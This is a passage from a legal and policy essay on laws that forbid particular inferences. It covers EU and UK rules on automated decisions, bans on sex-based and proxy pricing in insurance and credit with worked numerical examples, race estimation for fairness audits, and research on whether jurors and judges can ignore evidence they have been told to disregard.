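Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that their proposed right to reasonable inferences would have to fit with the CJEU's narrow view of data protection law and leave room for trade secrets, intellectual property, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. The trade-secret objection has weakened since they wrote. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court provided for trade secrets to be disclosed to a regulator or judge rather than to the public, and this approach would work just as well for a justification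 given in advance.

A harder problem is who decides what is "acceptable". Statisticians can test whether a model is reliable, but reasonable people disagree about whether a lender may consider someone's friends, and a company cannot look up the answer. A list of forbidden inferences is cruder and will miss things, but companies would know from it what to avoid. The proposal would probably work best alongside such a list, covering kinds of inference that no legislature has considered yet.

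The CJEU has since narrowed some of the gaps they described by extending Article 9 to inferred sensitive data and Article 22 to credit scores. Neither change requires a company to show that an inference is reasonable.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that a company may make them "only where" one of the existing exceptions applies. *Beyond Simplification*, by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Both versions allow automated decisions in only the same three cases, but the wording could still matter. Judges tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the CJEU relied on Article 22 being a prohibition when it ruled against SCHUFA.

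The proposed change to the contract exception matters more. At present, someone can argue that automation isn't "necessary" for a loan contract if the bank's staff could have assessed the application. The Commission would allow the exception even if a human could have made the decision. Most online lenders could then rely on it. A credit agency might try to as well, since the article refers to a contract with "a data controller" and does not clearly require that controller to be the company that computed the score. EDRi warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, and human intervention a formality.

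The EU's data protection regulators took a middle position in a joint opinion of February 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they wanted to keep the prohibition in principle and to clarify when a contract makes automation necessary.

The member states moved the same way. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that preserves the prohibition and its limited exemptions. The Council's June draft negotiating mandate, in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restores the wording about a right not to be subject to such decisions. But its preamble accepts the Commission's main point about contracts, that a company may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one. So the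 draft keeps the form of the current law but gives lenders much of the freedom the Commission wanted them to have.

The Omnibus would also affect the right of access, which OQ and the Uber drivers used to find out what had happened to them. The Commission would let companies refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting her data. An employer could try to use that against a worker collecting evidence for a dismissal claim. The Council's June draft would instead require the employer to show that the worker had an abusive intention, such as making the request only to cause damage. According to a European Trade Union Institute study reported by Turki, the Commission's proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

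Members of the European Parliament have tabled many amendments to the package, and noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 on data protection and online privacy.

### Britain's replacement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to automate an important decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data. The company can instead rely on most of the ordinary grounds for processing data, including its own legitimate interests. The main ground it cannot use is a new one called "recognised legitimate interests", which covers purposes such as preventing crime.

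The company must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention. These safeguards resemble the European ones, but in Britain they are the main protection for most people rather than a condition attached to an exception.

| | When a company may fully automate an important decision | When it may base that decision on sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
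| Current EU law | Necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or explicit consent | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest |
| Commission's proposal | The same, but the contract exception applies even if a human could decide | No change |
| Council's June draft | The current prohibition, with the Commission's view of contracts in the preamble | No change |
| Britain | On most ordinary legal grounds, with safeguards | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest where a contract or the law also requires or allows the decision |

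The British Act improves on Article 22 in one respect. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Having a clerk approve every score would probably not count as meaningful involvement. But ministers can make regulations on what counts, so a future government could lower the standard without passing a new Act.

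British courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria rulings but do not have to follow them, because the CJEU decided both after Britain left the EU. A British credit agency can therefore still argue that it only supplies scores and that the lender makes the decision.

Britain now applies its stricter rule on automated decisions only when a company uses sensitive data, which makes the law look more like an inference ban. A lender that labelled applicants as Muslim and automatically refused them would have to satisfy that rule. If its model refused the same people because of where they shop, without labelling anyone, a regulator would first have to establish that the shopping records were themselves sensitive data.

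## Bans on using accurate statistics about groups in insurance and credit

Parts of insurance and credit law forbid companies to apply accurate statistics about a group to its members. Where such a rule applies, a lender that refuses people because of where they shop cannot defend the refusal by showing that people who shop there default more often.

A pension fund already knows which of its members are women, and the law forbids it to charge an individual woman more because women live longer on average. A ban on pregnancy scores would instead cover a trait that the company has to infer, as Target did when it worked out which of its customers were pregnant.

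### Women's pensions in Los Angeles

Until 1975, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made female employees pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than men of the same age, seniority and salary, who received the same monthly pension. Mortality tables and the department's own records showed that its about 2,000 female employees would live a few years longer on average than its 10,000 male employees, and so collect more payments. One woman's contributions came to $18,171.40 with interest, while a similar man would have paid $12,843.53.

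In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to two that requiring women to contribute more than men to an employer's pension fund was sex discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that women as a class live longer than men. But many women die before the average man does, and those women had taken home less pay and would get nothing in return. Stevens wrote that even a true generalisation about a group does not justify disqualifying someone it does not fit.

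The department argued that without the extra charge, men would subsidise women's pensions. Stevens replied that group insurance is full of subsidies, such as those from healthy people to sick ones. The department also hadn't applied its own principle where doing so would have helped women. It charged men and women equally for death benefits, even though these are worth less to people who live longer. Its argument would also justify setting pension contributions by race, since a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite baby, yet Title VII plainly bars employers from doing that.

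Chief Justice Warren Burger made the actuaries' case in dissent. Insurers had used separate actuarial tables for men and women since at least 1843. An employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for a job, but nobody can test how long she will live, so Burger thought a reliable table treated her as individually as possible. *Manhart Case Brief Submitted By Society and Academy* (Grubbs, 1978) describes a brief that two professional bodies of actuaries also filed.

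Burger was right that longevity is different from strength. But a mortality table only shows how much more the average woman's pension costs, not whether women or all employees should pay for the difference. The majority thought Congress had already decided who should pay.

The majority also saw no evidence of adverse selection, the problem insurers raise about bans on using genetic information. A man who disliked subsidising his female colleagues' pensions would have had to quit his job to avoid it. The risk is greater when people buy insurance for themselves and can buy less.

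Employers could still get around the ruling by giving each retiree an equal sum to spend on the open market, where insurers used sex-based tables. In *Arizona v. Norris*, the US Supreme Court (1983) partly closed this loophole by holding that an employer could not offer its staff a choice of insurers that all paid women less per month than men.

### Lenders and the chance of having children

Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, American lenders often ignored or discounted a young wife's earnings because she might have a baby and stop working. Many women did stop, so the prediction had some statistical basis. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the regulation under the Act, a lender judging creditworthiness may not now "make assumptions or use aggregate statistics" about how likely any category of people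 is to have or raise children, or to lose income as a result.

This rule comes closer than *Manhart* to banning an inference, because it covers assumptions as well as calculations. A loan officer who merely thinks "she'll be on leave within a year" while assessing an application has broken it, though nobody could prove that from the thought alone. A companion rule makes enforcement easier by barring lenders from asking about birth control or plans to have children.

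The regulation also requires lenders to assess part-time earnings and alimony from the applicant's own circumstances rather than from group averages. Lenders may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but may not count old age against an applicant aged 62 or over. So a lender may favor older applicants if statistics show that they repay more reliably, but may not penalize them if statistics show that they repay less reliably.

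Lenders may not consider one particular proxy, whether the telephone listing is in the applicant's name, but they may consider whether the applicant's home has a telephone. Married couples usually listed the telephone under the husband's name, so a missing listing would mostly have identified wives.

### Test-Achats

A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states permit differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used this exemption in its law on life insurance. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the law, and the country's constitutional court asked the CJEU whether the exemption was valid.

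Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General, advised the court to strike it down. She argued in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* (Kokott, 2010) that sex was only statistically linked to the risks. Lifespan also depends heavily on work, diet, smoking and other habits, which are harder to record. Insurers used sex as a "substitute criterion" for these largely because it was convenient. She compared this to charging people more for health insurance based on their skin colour because skin cancer rates vary with it, which she thought nobody would accept. She also cited *Manhart*.

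In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the CJEU reached the same result on narrower grounds. It reasoned that the directive's purpose was equal premiums and that the directive treated men and women as being in comparable situations. An exemption with no end date worked against that purpose, so the court declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012.

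The CJEU's reasoning does not depend on whether the actuaries' figures were right, and it does not establish that sex-based pricing always violates fundamental rights. Kokott thought the legislators could in principle have left insurance out of the directive altogether.

Insurers objected that they would have to ignore real differences in cost. In a study for the Association of British Insurers (ABI 2010), the consultancy Oxera reported that men and women differ significantly in their risks of accidents, illness and death. For some products, sex was the second most important factor in the price, after age. Kokott answered that higher premiums for some customers would normally be matched by lower premiums for others, and that no party had claimed the change would seriously endanger insurers' finances.

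The EU ban on sex-based insurance pricing is narrower than it seems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain that insurers may still record customers' sex and use it to estimate their total costs, as long as it does not change what an individual pays or receives. They may aim advertisements at women to attract customers who cost less to insure. They may also charge a woman more because breast cancer runs in her family without charging her brother more, since the same family history indicates a different risk for him.

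The Commission also concluded that the ruling did not affect workplace pensions, where a separate directive allowed different benefits for men and women if actuarial data justified them. So European law restricts sex-based pricing in policies people buy for themselves but allows some of it in workplace pensions, which is roughly the reverse of the American rulings.

### How a proxy brings back a forbidden trait

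An insurer can remove sex from its model and still charge women based on their sex, because other information may identify them well enough. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* gives the example of lending software that ignores race but rejects people who attended a particular high school.

Suppose half of an insurer's customers belong to group A. Claims cost an average of 150 per customer in group A and 100 per customer outside it. The insurer may use people's jobs but not their group membership. In group A, 80% of customers have a certain job, compared with 20% of other customers. The job itself has no effect on claims.

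The insurer fits a model to past claims without any data on groups. Of the customers with the job, 80% are in group A, so their claims average

$$0.8 \times 150 + 0.2 \times 100 = 140$$

Only 20% of customers without the job are in group A, so theirs average 110. The model sets these two averages as prices, so it is right on average for each job. But group A pays 134 on average (80% of its members pay 140 and the rest pay 110), while everyone else pays 116. Removing group membership from the model has cut the gap from 50 to 18.

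| Customer | Share of customers | Price if the model knows the group | Price if it ignores the group | Price after averaging the group out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In group A, has the job | 40% | 150 | 140 | 125 |
| In group A, does not have the job | 10% | 150 | 110 | 125 |
| Not in group A, has the job | 10% | 100 | 140 | 125 |
| Not in group A, does not have the job | 40% | 100 | 110 | 125 |

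The worst-off customers are those outside group A who have the job. They cost the insurer 100 but pay 140, because most people with the job belong to group A.

The gap grows as the insurer collects more data. If it adds a second trait that is just as closely linked to group A but otherwise unrelated to the job, group A pays about 26 more than everyone else. With enough such traits, the model could identify group A almost perfectly, and the gap would approach 50, as if the insurer had never removed group membership. This can happen even if nobody at the company intends it or knows which customers are in group A.

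### Averaging the trait out

Economists and actuaries have proposed a way to remove the proxy effect while still using the permitted data. Pope and Sydnor (2011) developed the method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* and illustrated it with data from an American scheme for profiling unemployed workers. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) worked out the mathematics of essentially the same method for insurance in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*.

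Let $\mu(x,g)$ be the expected cost of a customer with permitted information $x$ in group $g$. A model that ignores the group charges

$$\sum_g \mu(x,g)\,P(g \mid x)$$

where $P(g \mid x)$ is the chance that someone with information $x$ belongs to group $g$. That chance is the forbidden inference, and it enters the price even though the model never states it. The remedy is to estimate costs using group membership and then replace that chance with the group's share of all customers:

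$$\sum_g \mu(x,g)\,P(g)$$

In the example, half of all customers are in group A, so everybody pays $0.5 \times 150 + 0.5 \times 100 = 125$. The job no longer affects the price, which is correct because it never affected claims.

The method keeps any effect the job itself has on claims. Suppose the job is dangerous and adds 20 to anyone's claims. A model that ignores the group would charge people with the job 160 and others 110, a difference of 50. After averaging, the prices are 145 and 125, a difference of 20. Group A would still pay 12 more on average than everyone else, because more of its members do dangerous work. The method removes the inference about who is in group A but does not guarantee that both groups pay the same, so it will not satisfy someone who objects to unequal outcomes as such.

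One technical problem is that the averaged prices may not add up to the right total. In an invented portfolio with 112 claims, Lindholm and colleagues' prices covered only about 111, though changing the weights could correct this. Another problem is that the calculation can fail when a trait occurs in only one group. For example, if some customers have degrees from a girls' college, there can be no data on what a man with the same degree would cost to insure.

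The more awkward problem is that the insurer needs to know which past customers were in group A. A new customer doesn't have to reveal her group to get a quote, but some past customers must have revealed theirs for the insurer to separate the effect of the group from the effect of the job. This is easy enough for sex in Europe, where insurers may still record it, but much harder for race or religion. Researchers have tried to reduce the information required. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the approach to sensitive data altered to protect privacy.

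The remedy of using race to build a credit model and then averaging it out may also break the rules it is meant to serve. American credit rules forbid a lender to take race into account "in any system of evaluating" creditworthiness. The lender could argue that race does not affect any applicant's score relative to another's, but on a literal reading of the rules, it would still have used race in the system.

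### British motor premiums after 2012

The Test-Achats ruling is a real-world test of what happens when insurers lose an accurate predictor. Young men have more serious accidents than young women, so women generally paid less for car insurance. The British government predicted that the ban would raise women's premiums by over £900 million a year in total, according to Pinsent Masons' *Female motorists face £900m hike in annual insurance premiums, Government says*. In October 2012, two months before the ban took effect, Claims Journal (2012) reported an analysis of 21.6 million quotes in which men's cover cost £111 more on average than women's.

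The first results fitted the prediction. Uswitch (2013), a price comparison site, compared quotes for more than 20,000 drivers before and after the ban. Women's average premiums rose by 8%, men's fell by 6%, and the gap between them shrank from 14% to 2%. Uswitch reported a 50% increase for women aged 17 and 18. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22% after gender-based pricing* (2013) reported a smaller rise of 22.1%, or £231, for women aged 17 to 19.

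A year later, the effect looked smaller still. Newcastle University (2016) cites GoCompare, another comparison site, whose study of 7 million quotes found that premiums had fallen by £146 overall by November 2013. Only women aged 17 to 20 were paying more, by £9. Premiums had already been falling before the ban took effect, so the £9 rise does not measure what the ban cost young women. Relative to the average driver's premiums, theirs rose by about £155. All these figures come from quotes on commercial websites, which attract different customers, and the quotes may not reflect what people finally paid.

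The gap between men's and women's premiums later widened again. The blog post *sheilas wheels within sheilas wheels* says that within a few years it was much wider than before the ban, and attributes this to insurers putting more weight on mileage, claims, convictions and occupation. An insurance executive quoted in Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms* also attributes men's higher quotes to differences in these factors, and denies that sex or title plays a part.

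One explanation is that insurers had been using sex as a rough substitute for driving behaviour, as Kokott suggested, and started measuring the behaviour itself. A careful man would then pay less than he did before the ban, and a reckless woman would pay more. The ban would have made prices more accurate for individuals while leaving men worse off on average. The other explanation is that insurers used proxies to infer customers' sex. Both would produce a gap between men's and women's premiums, so the gap alone is not enough to tell which is correct.

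Mileage and convictions are obviously connected to accidents, but occupation's connection is more doubtful. Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* reports the view of the credit rating agency Fitch that a person's job is evidence about their driving habits and lifestyle, and that insurers used it before the ban. But a legitimate factor can become a proxy even if no one introduced it for that purpose. In the example of the dangerous job, removing the group from the model raised the charge for the job from 20 to 50. The useful test is therefore whether insurers charge more for a male-dominated occupation than is justified by its effect on risk when men and women are considered separately.

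Similarly, the Commission's guidelines allow insurers to use factors correlated with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". Car insurers may use engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not the driver's height or weight. The guidelines do not specify how much an insurer may charge for a factor that is partly a true risk factor and partly a proxy for sex.

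### Illinois and the postcode

Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has explicitly forbidden employers to use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion.

An applicant can understand a ban on a named proxy, and an investigator can check whether a postcode is among a model's inputs. But if it is, the employer may say that it used postcodes only to estimate commuting time, and the phrase "as a proxy" makes that defence possible.

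The ban alone would also do little against a model with plenty of other data. In the two-trait example, removing one trait reduces what group A overpays from about 26 to 18. An employer that deletes postcodes may still have applicants' schools, previous workplaces and names.

Illinois also forbids AI that "has the effect of" subjecting workers to discrimination on the basis of a protected characteristic, so a rejected applicant can bring a claim without identifying the proxy. She would usually need to show that the software rejected a disproportionate number of people from her group, which requires knowing which applicants belonged to it.

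### Estimating race in order to test for it

Companies often don't know their customers' race, and US law generally bars lenders from asking for it outside mortgage lending. Auditors therefore estimate it from names and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname and adjusts it based on where the customer lives.

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black, compared with 12% of the whole population, and that a customer with this name lives in a neighbourhood that is 50% Black. If name and neighbourhood are otherwise unrelated within each racial group, the chance that she is Black is

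$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.50 / 0.12}{0.40 \times 0.50 / 0.12 + 0.60 \times 0.50 / 0.88} \approx 0.83$$

An auditor can then compare prices or refusals across thousands of customers, weighting each by these probabilities.

Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination by insurers that use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models. In 2023 the state's insurance regulator published a draft rule that would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race from first names, surnames and addresses, then check whether some groups were refused more often or charged more. A statistically significant difference of at least 5 percentage points in refusals, or 5% in price, would trigger further tests to find which data was responsible.

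Meta, Facebook's owner, uses estimated race to adjust its advertising system as well as to test it. In June 2022, it settled a housing discrimination case brought by the US Justice Department, which alleged that Meta's ad delivery software steered housing adverts partly by race and sex. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty available, and agreed to build a correction system. The system compares the estimated racial mix of the people who see a housing advert with that of the wider audience the advertiser selected. If the two differ too much, it changes whom the advert reaches next. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the racial difference to 10% or less for 81% of the larger housing adverts. The settlement was due to expire in June 2026.

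These audits rely on an inference that other laws restrict. An auditor who estimated race this way in the EU would be processing sensitive data under Article 9. But an inference ban with no exception for testing would make it much harder to find out whether a company's model used race through a proxy. A sensible exception would let auditors estimate the trait, report only totals and keep the individual estimates away from anyone who makes decisions about customers.

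Errors in the estimates can also make the measured gap too small or too large. The insurer in the example charges group A 18 more on average. Suppose an auditor correctly guesses group membership for 80% of people in each group. If the mistakes are unrelated to price, the auditor will find a gap of only about 11, because each estimated group contains members of the other. But if the auditor guesses from the same job that the insurer uses to set prices, the auditor will find a gap of 30. This is a concern when both the company and the auditor rely on addresses. Auditors should check their estimates against a sample of customers who have stated their race.

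### Federal policy on discriminatory effects

Testing for unequal results is most useful when unequal results can break the law. American courts have long allowed some disparate impact claims, which do not require proof of intent, though not under GINA. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest possible priority. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department repealed its rules against discriminatory effects in programmes that receive federal money.

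The agencies cannot abolish all disparate impact claims, because Congress wrote them into employment law in 1991 and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. Workers and tenants can still sue, but they usually have to obtain the data and pay for the analysis themselves. State laws like Illinois's also remain in force.

Credit law has changed more. The CFPB's regulation used to say that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply to lending, but in November 2025 the bureau proposed to reverse this. The National Fair Housing Alliance objected in *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that the proposal contradicted what Congress intended and would unfairly exclude many people from credit. By August 2026 the regulation stated that the Act does not provide for an effects test. Courts could still read the Act differently, since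 they no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute.

The regulation still forbids proxies that a lender intentionally designs or applies to favour or harm a protected group. A lender that chose the job in the worked example because it identified group A would break the rule. If the lender's software found the same pattern by itself and nobody noticed, the lender would comply even though group A could pay just as much extra.

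## Telling jurors not to draw an inference

Courts sometimes let jurors keep a fact in mind but tell them not to draw one particular conclusion from it, because a judge cannot delete the fact from their memory the way a lender can delete race or postcodes from its data. This is probably the oldest attempt to forbid a single step of reasoning in a mind that can reason about anything. At a murder trial in London in 1692, the judge interrupted a witness who had started describing an earlier crime by the defendant, and asked whether the prosecution meant to put the man's whole life on trial.

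### Past crimes and silence

Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence is the main rule on past crimes in American federal courts. *Rule 404. Character Evidence; Crimes or Other Acts* prohibits using a past crime or other act to prove a person's character in order to show that the person acted the same way again. A prosecutor may use the same act to prove something else, such as motive, intent, knowledge or the absence of a mistake.

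Suppose a bookkeeper is on trial for paying a false invoice and says she did not realise it was false. Jurors may hear that she knowingly paid a false invoice in her last job, and conclude that she knew what one looked like. The rule forbids them from using the same lawful information to conclude that she is the kind of person who steals, and so probably stole this time.

In practice, the two are hard to separate. The earlier invoice makes an honest mistake less likely partly because people who have stolen before are more likely to steal again. *Character Assassination*, a Columbia Law Review article, observes that courts use Rule 404(b) to admit past acts in criminal trials every day. Since December 2020, prosecutors have had to state in advance the permitted purpose of such evidence and the reasoning that supports it. This resembles the advance justification that Wachter and Mittelstadt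 proposed for companies, but it binds only the prosecutor, and jurors never have to write down their reasoning.

Eddie Griffin did not testify about his guilt at his murder trial in California. The prosecutor told the jurors that the victim could not tell her side of the story and that Griffin would not tell his. The judge told them they could hold his failure to explain certain facts against him. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that neither prosecutors nor judges may invite jurors to treat a defendant's silence as evidence of guilt, because this penalises people for using their constitutional right not to testify.

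*Griffin* restrained the lawyers and the judge, but jurors could still infer guilt from silence on their own. In *Carter v. Kentucky* (1981), the court held that a judge must tell jurors not to draw that inference if the defendant asks for the instruction. The court conceded that no judge can stop jurors from speculating about why a defendant stays silent, and expected the instruction only to reduce the speculation.

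Rule 404(b) mainly protects accuracy, since jurors may make too much of an old crime or want to punish the defendant for it again. The ban on using silence instead protects a right, and would apply even if guilty people did stay silent more often. Legislators can also decide to allow a prohibited inference. Federal Evidence Review records that Congress adopted separate rules in 1994 for sexual assault and child molestation cases, which let jurors treat earlier offences of that kind as evidence of a tendency. England changed its law in the same year to let jurors draw conclusions from a defendant's silence at trial.

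### Exclusion, instructions and separate trials

The most reliable way to stop jurors from drawing an inference is to keep the underlying fact from them. A federal judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Sometimes the judge can withhold only the most damaging part. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), a man charged with possessing a gun as a convicted felon offered to admit that he was one. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have accepted the offer, which would have kept jurors from learning that the earlier crime was an assault.

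Excluding a fact doesn't rely on anyone's self-control, but it also keeps jurors from using the fact for proper purposes. When a fact has a permitted use, judges usually admit it with an instruction. *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (Sklansky, 2013) distinguishes a limiting instruction, which tells jurors not to use evidence for a certain inference, from an instruction to disregard, which tells them to ignore something they should not have heard. The bookkeeper's jurors would get a limiting instruction about the earlier invoice. If a witness blurted out that the bookkeeper had once been arrested for drunk driving, the judge would tell jurors to disregard it.

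Courts presume that jurors follow instructions, but in some cases they don't trust jurors to do so. George Bruton and a man named Evans stood trial together for an armed postal robbery. A postal inspector testified that Evans had confessed and named Bruton as his partner. Evans did not testify, so Bruton's lawyer could not cross-examine him. The judge told the jurors to use the confession against Evans but ignore it when they considered Bruton. They convicted both men. An appeals court set aside Evans's conviction because the police had obtained his confession improperly, but it upheld Bruton's because of the judge's instruction.

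In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court reversed Bruton's conviction too. It found a substantial risk that the jurors had used his codefendant's confession against him despite the judge's instructions. It quoted a California ruling that a jury cannot believe that A committed a crime with B and then ignore the conclusion that B committed it with A. After *Bruton*, a prosecutor who wants to use such a confession can try the defendants separately, so that the other defendant's jurors never hear it.

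A second trial is expensive, so prosecutors often edit the confession instead. In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed a confession with every reference to the other defendant removed, even though other evidence linked her to the confession. In *Samia v. United States* (2023), it allowed one that replaced the defendant's name with "the other person". Three justices dissented, and they had a point, since jurors who see two men on trial together can easily guess who the other person is. The court has admitted that its general presumption that jurors follow instructions is "rooted less in the absolute certitude that the presumption is true" than in practical need.

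### Experiments with mock jurors

The most informative experiments compare three groups of people who read or watch the same trial. Let $c_0$ be the conviction rate among those who never hear a piece of evidence, $c_1$ the rate among those who hear it and may use it, and $c_2$ the rate among those who hear it and must disregard it. The share of the evidence's effect that the instruction removes is

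$$\frac{c_1 - c_2}{c_1 - c_0}$$

In 1997 Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave students a summary of a murder case with weak evidence. Without a recording of the defendant incriminating himself on the telephone, 24% voted to convict. With the recording, 79% did. When the judge told them to disregard it because the police had recorded the call illegally, 55% voted to convict, so the instruction removed 44% of the recording's effect. When the judge told them to disregard it because it was too unclear to make out, 24% voted to convict.

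The apparently perfect obedience in that last result may not show that jurors can ignore evidence when told to, because jurors who think a recording is unintelligible have no reason to rely on it anyway. The jurors who heard about the illegal recording had to resist a conclusion they probably believed. Most inference bans require this harder kind of restraint, as when an employer knows that a worker carries a harmful gene variant and has to ignore that fact.

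*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence still affected verdicts after the judge told jurors to disregard it, though the remaining effect was small on average. Instructions worked better when the judge gave a reason that bore on the truth, such as that the evidence was unreliable or irrelevant, than when the judge gave no reason or said that the police had obtained the evidence illegally.

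Giving a reason does not always help. In a 1995 experiment by Kerri Pickel, jurors disregarded a defendant's earlier conviction when the judge simply told them to, but not when the judge also explained the law. An instruction can even backfire. In a University of Chicago experiment from the 1950s, mock juries awarded $37,000 on average when they heard that the defendant in a car accident case was insured, and $46,000 when they were also instructed to disregard it. A defence lawyer may therefore sensibly decide not to ask for the instruction about silence.

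Sklansky reviewed 33 published studies and argues that they show instructions work imperfectly, though many lawyers and psychologists conclude from such results that instructions are useless. Some studies never measured $c_1$. They compared jurors who were told to disregard evidence with jurors who never heard it, which tests whether an instruction works perfectly but not whether it works at all. Other studies used instructions that made little sense. One instruction told jurors to use an earlier conviction only to help decide who had robbed a bank, which lets them reason that a past criminal probably did it.

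Most of the studies also left out deliberation, although jurors who have to argue aloud may remind each other of the rules. Only four of the tests that Steblay and colleagues combined measured verdicts after deliberation. These suggest that deliberation helps, but an earlier Canadian experiment found that it made the effect of a past conviction stronger. Sklansky's view seems right overall, since an instruction that removes half of an unfair effect is much better than none, although a defendant could still be convicted because of the other half.

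In 1994 Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer asked mock jurors how they would vote and what they believed. After deliberating, jurors who were told to disregard evidence changed their verdicts but not their beliefs about whether the defendant was guilty. So an instruction may be better at stopping jurors from using a conclusion than at stopping them from reaching it. That would be enough to protect a defendant, who mainly cares about the verdict.

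Researchers have since looked for ways to strengthen instructions. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* describes tests of four additions, including giving jurors a substantive reason to ignore the evidence and having them commit to ignoring it.

### Whether judges do better

Judges know the rules and have practice in applying them. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested 265 American judges at five training conferences. Each judge read several short cases. In each case, only some of the judges saw information that the law required them to ignore. The figures for those judges exclude any who ruled that they could use it.

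| What the judges had to ignore | Decision | Judges who did not see it | Judges who saw it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 | Yes |
| A demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 | Yes |
| A plaintiff's admission to his lawyer that he had no case | Ruled for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% | Yes |
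| The sexual history of a woman who reported a rape | Convicted the defendant | 49% | 20% | Yes |
| An injured plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 | Marginally |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 86 months | Yes |
| Drugs and a gun that a search had turned up | Found good grounds for the search | 24% | 28% | No |
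| A confession obtained after police refused the suspect a lawyer | Convicted the defendant | 18% | 21% | No |

In three of these cases (the admission, the sexual history and the fraud convictions), the judges were influenced by information they had just ruled inadmissible. Yet they largely ignored a confession that included details only the robber was likely to know. This may be because judges strongly support the rule against such confessions, whereas the students in the telephone experiment had only a brief statement that the police had broken the law. But the samples were small. If seeing the drugs and gun had raised approval of the search by 10 percentage points, the study would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting the increase.

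Sklansky's objection about missing comparisons applies here too. Wistrich and colleagues did not randomly assign any judges to a group that could freely use the information. The study therefore shows that judges often fail to ignore such information completely, but not how much they reduced its influence.

### Evidence from real trials

Both bans affect defendants with a criminal record. If they testify, the prosecutor can often bring up earlier convictions to attack their honesty, and the judge tells jurors to use the convictions only for that purpose. If they stay silent to keep the record out, the judge can only ask jurors not to infer guilt from silence. In 2009 Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans reported on more than 300 criminal trials in four American counties, where 60% of defendants without a record testified, compared with 45% of those with one. When the other evidence was weak,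 juries that learned of a record seemed more likely to convict. The study was observational, so the cases where jurors learned of a record may have differed in other ways.

Researchers have only occasionally watched real juries deliberate, but Sklansky describes a project that filmed 50 civil juries in Arizona. Instructions about insurance seemed only partly effective. Jurors often speculated about insurance even when nobody had mentioned it at the trial, so a rule that controls what people hear cannot stop them from guessing about what they haven't heard.

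### Jurors and general-purpose models

A juror under a limiting instruction is much like a language model that a company has told not to infer a customer's religion. Both have information with legitimate uses, both can reach the forbidden conclusion on their own, and their answers may not reveal whether they did. Roughly as courts do, a company could withhold the revealing fact from the model, instruct the model not to draw the conclusion, or give the decision to a separate system that never receives the fact. *Bruton* suggests that an instruction is least adequate when the decision-maker can hardly avoid drawing the conclusion from something they have to consider anyway.

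Compliance is harder to check in jurors than in a model. A court cannot inspect a juror's brain, or make the bookkeeper's jurors forget the earlier invoice and decide the case again. Researchers can estimate an average effect by comparing groups in experiments, but they cannot tell whether the forbidden inference changed a particular verdict. With a model, a developer can run it again on altered facts, and researchers can examine its internal state, though they can't yet interpret it completely.

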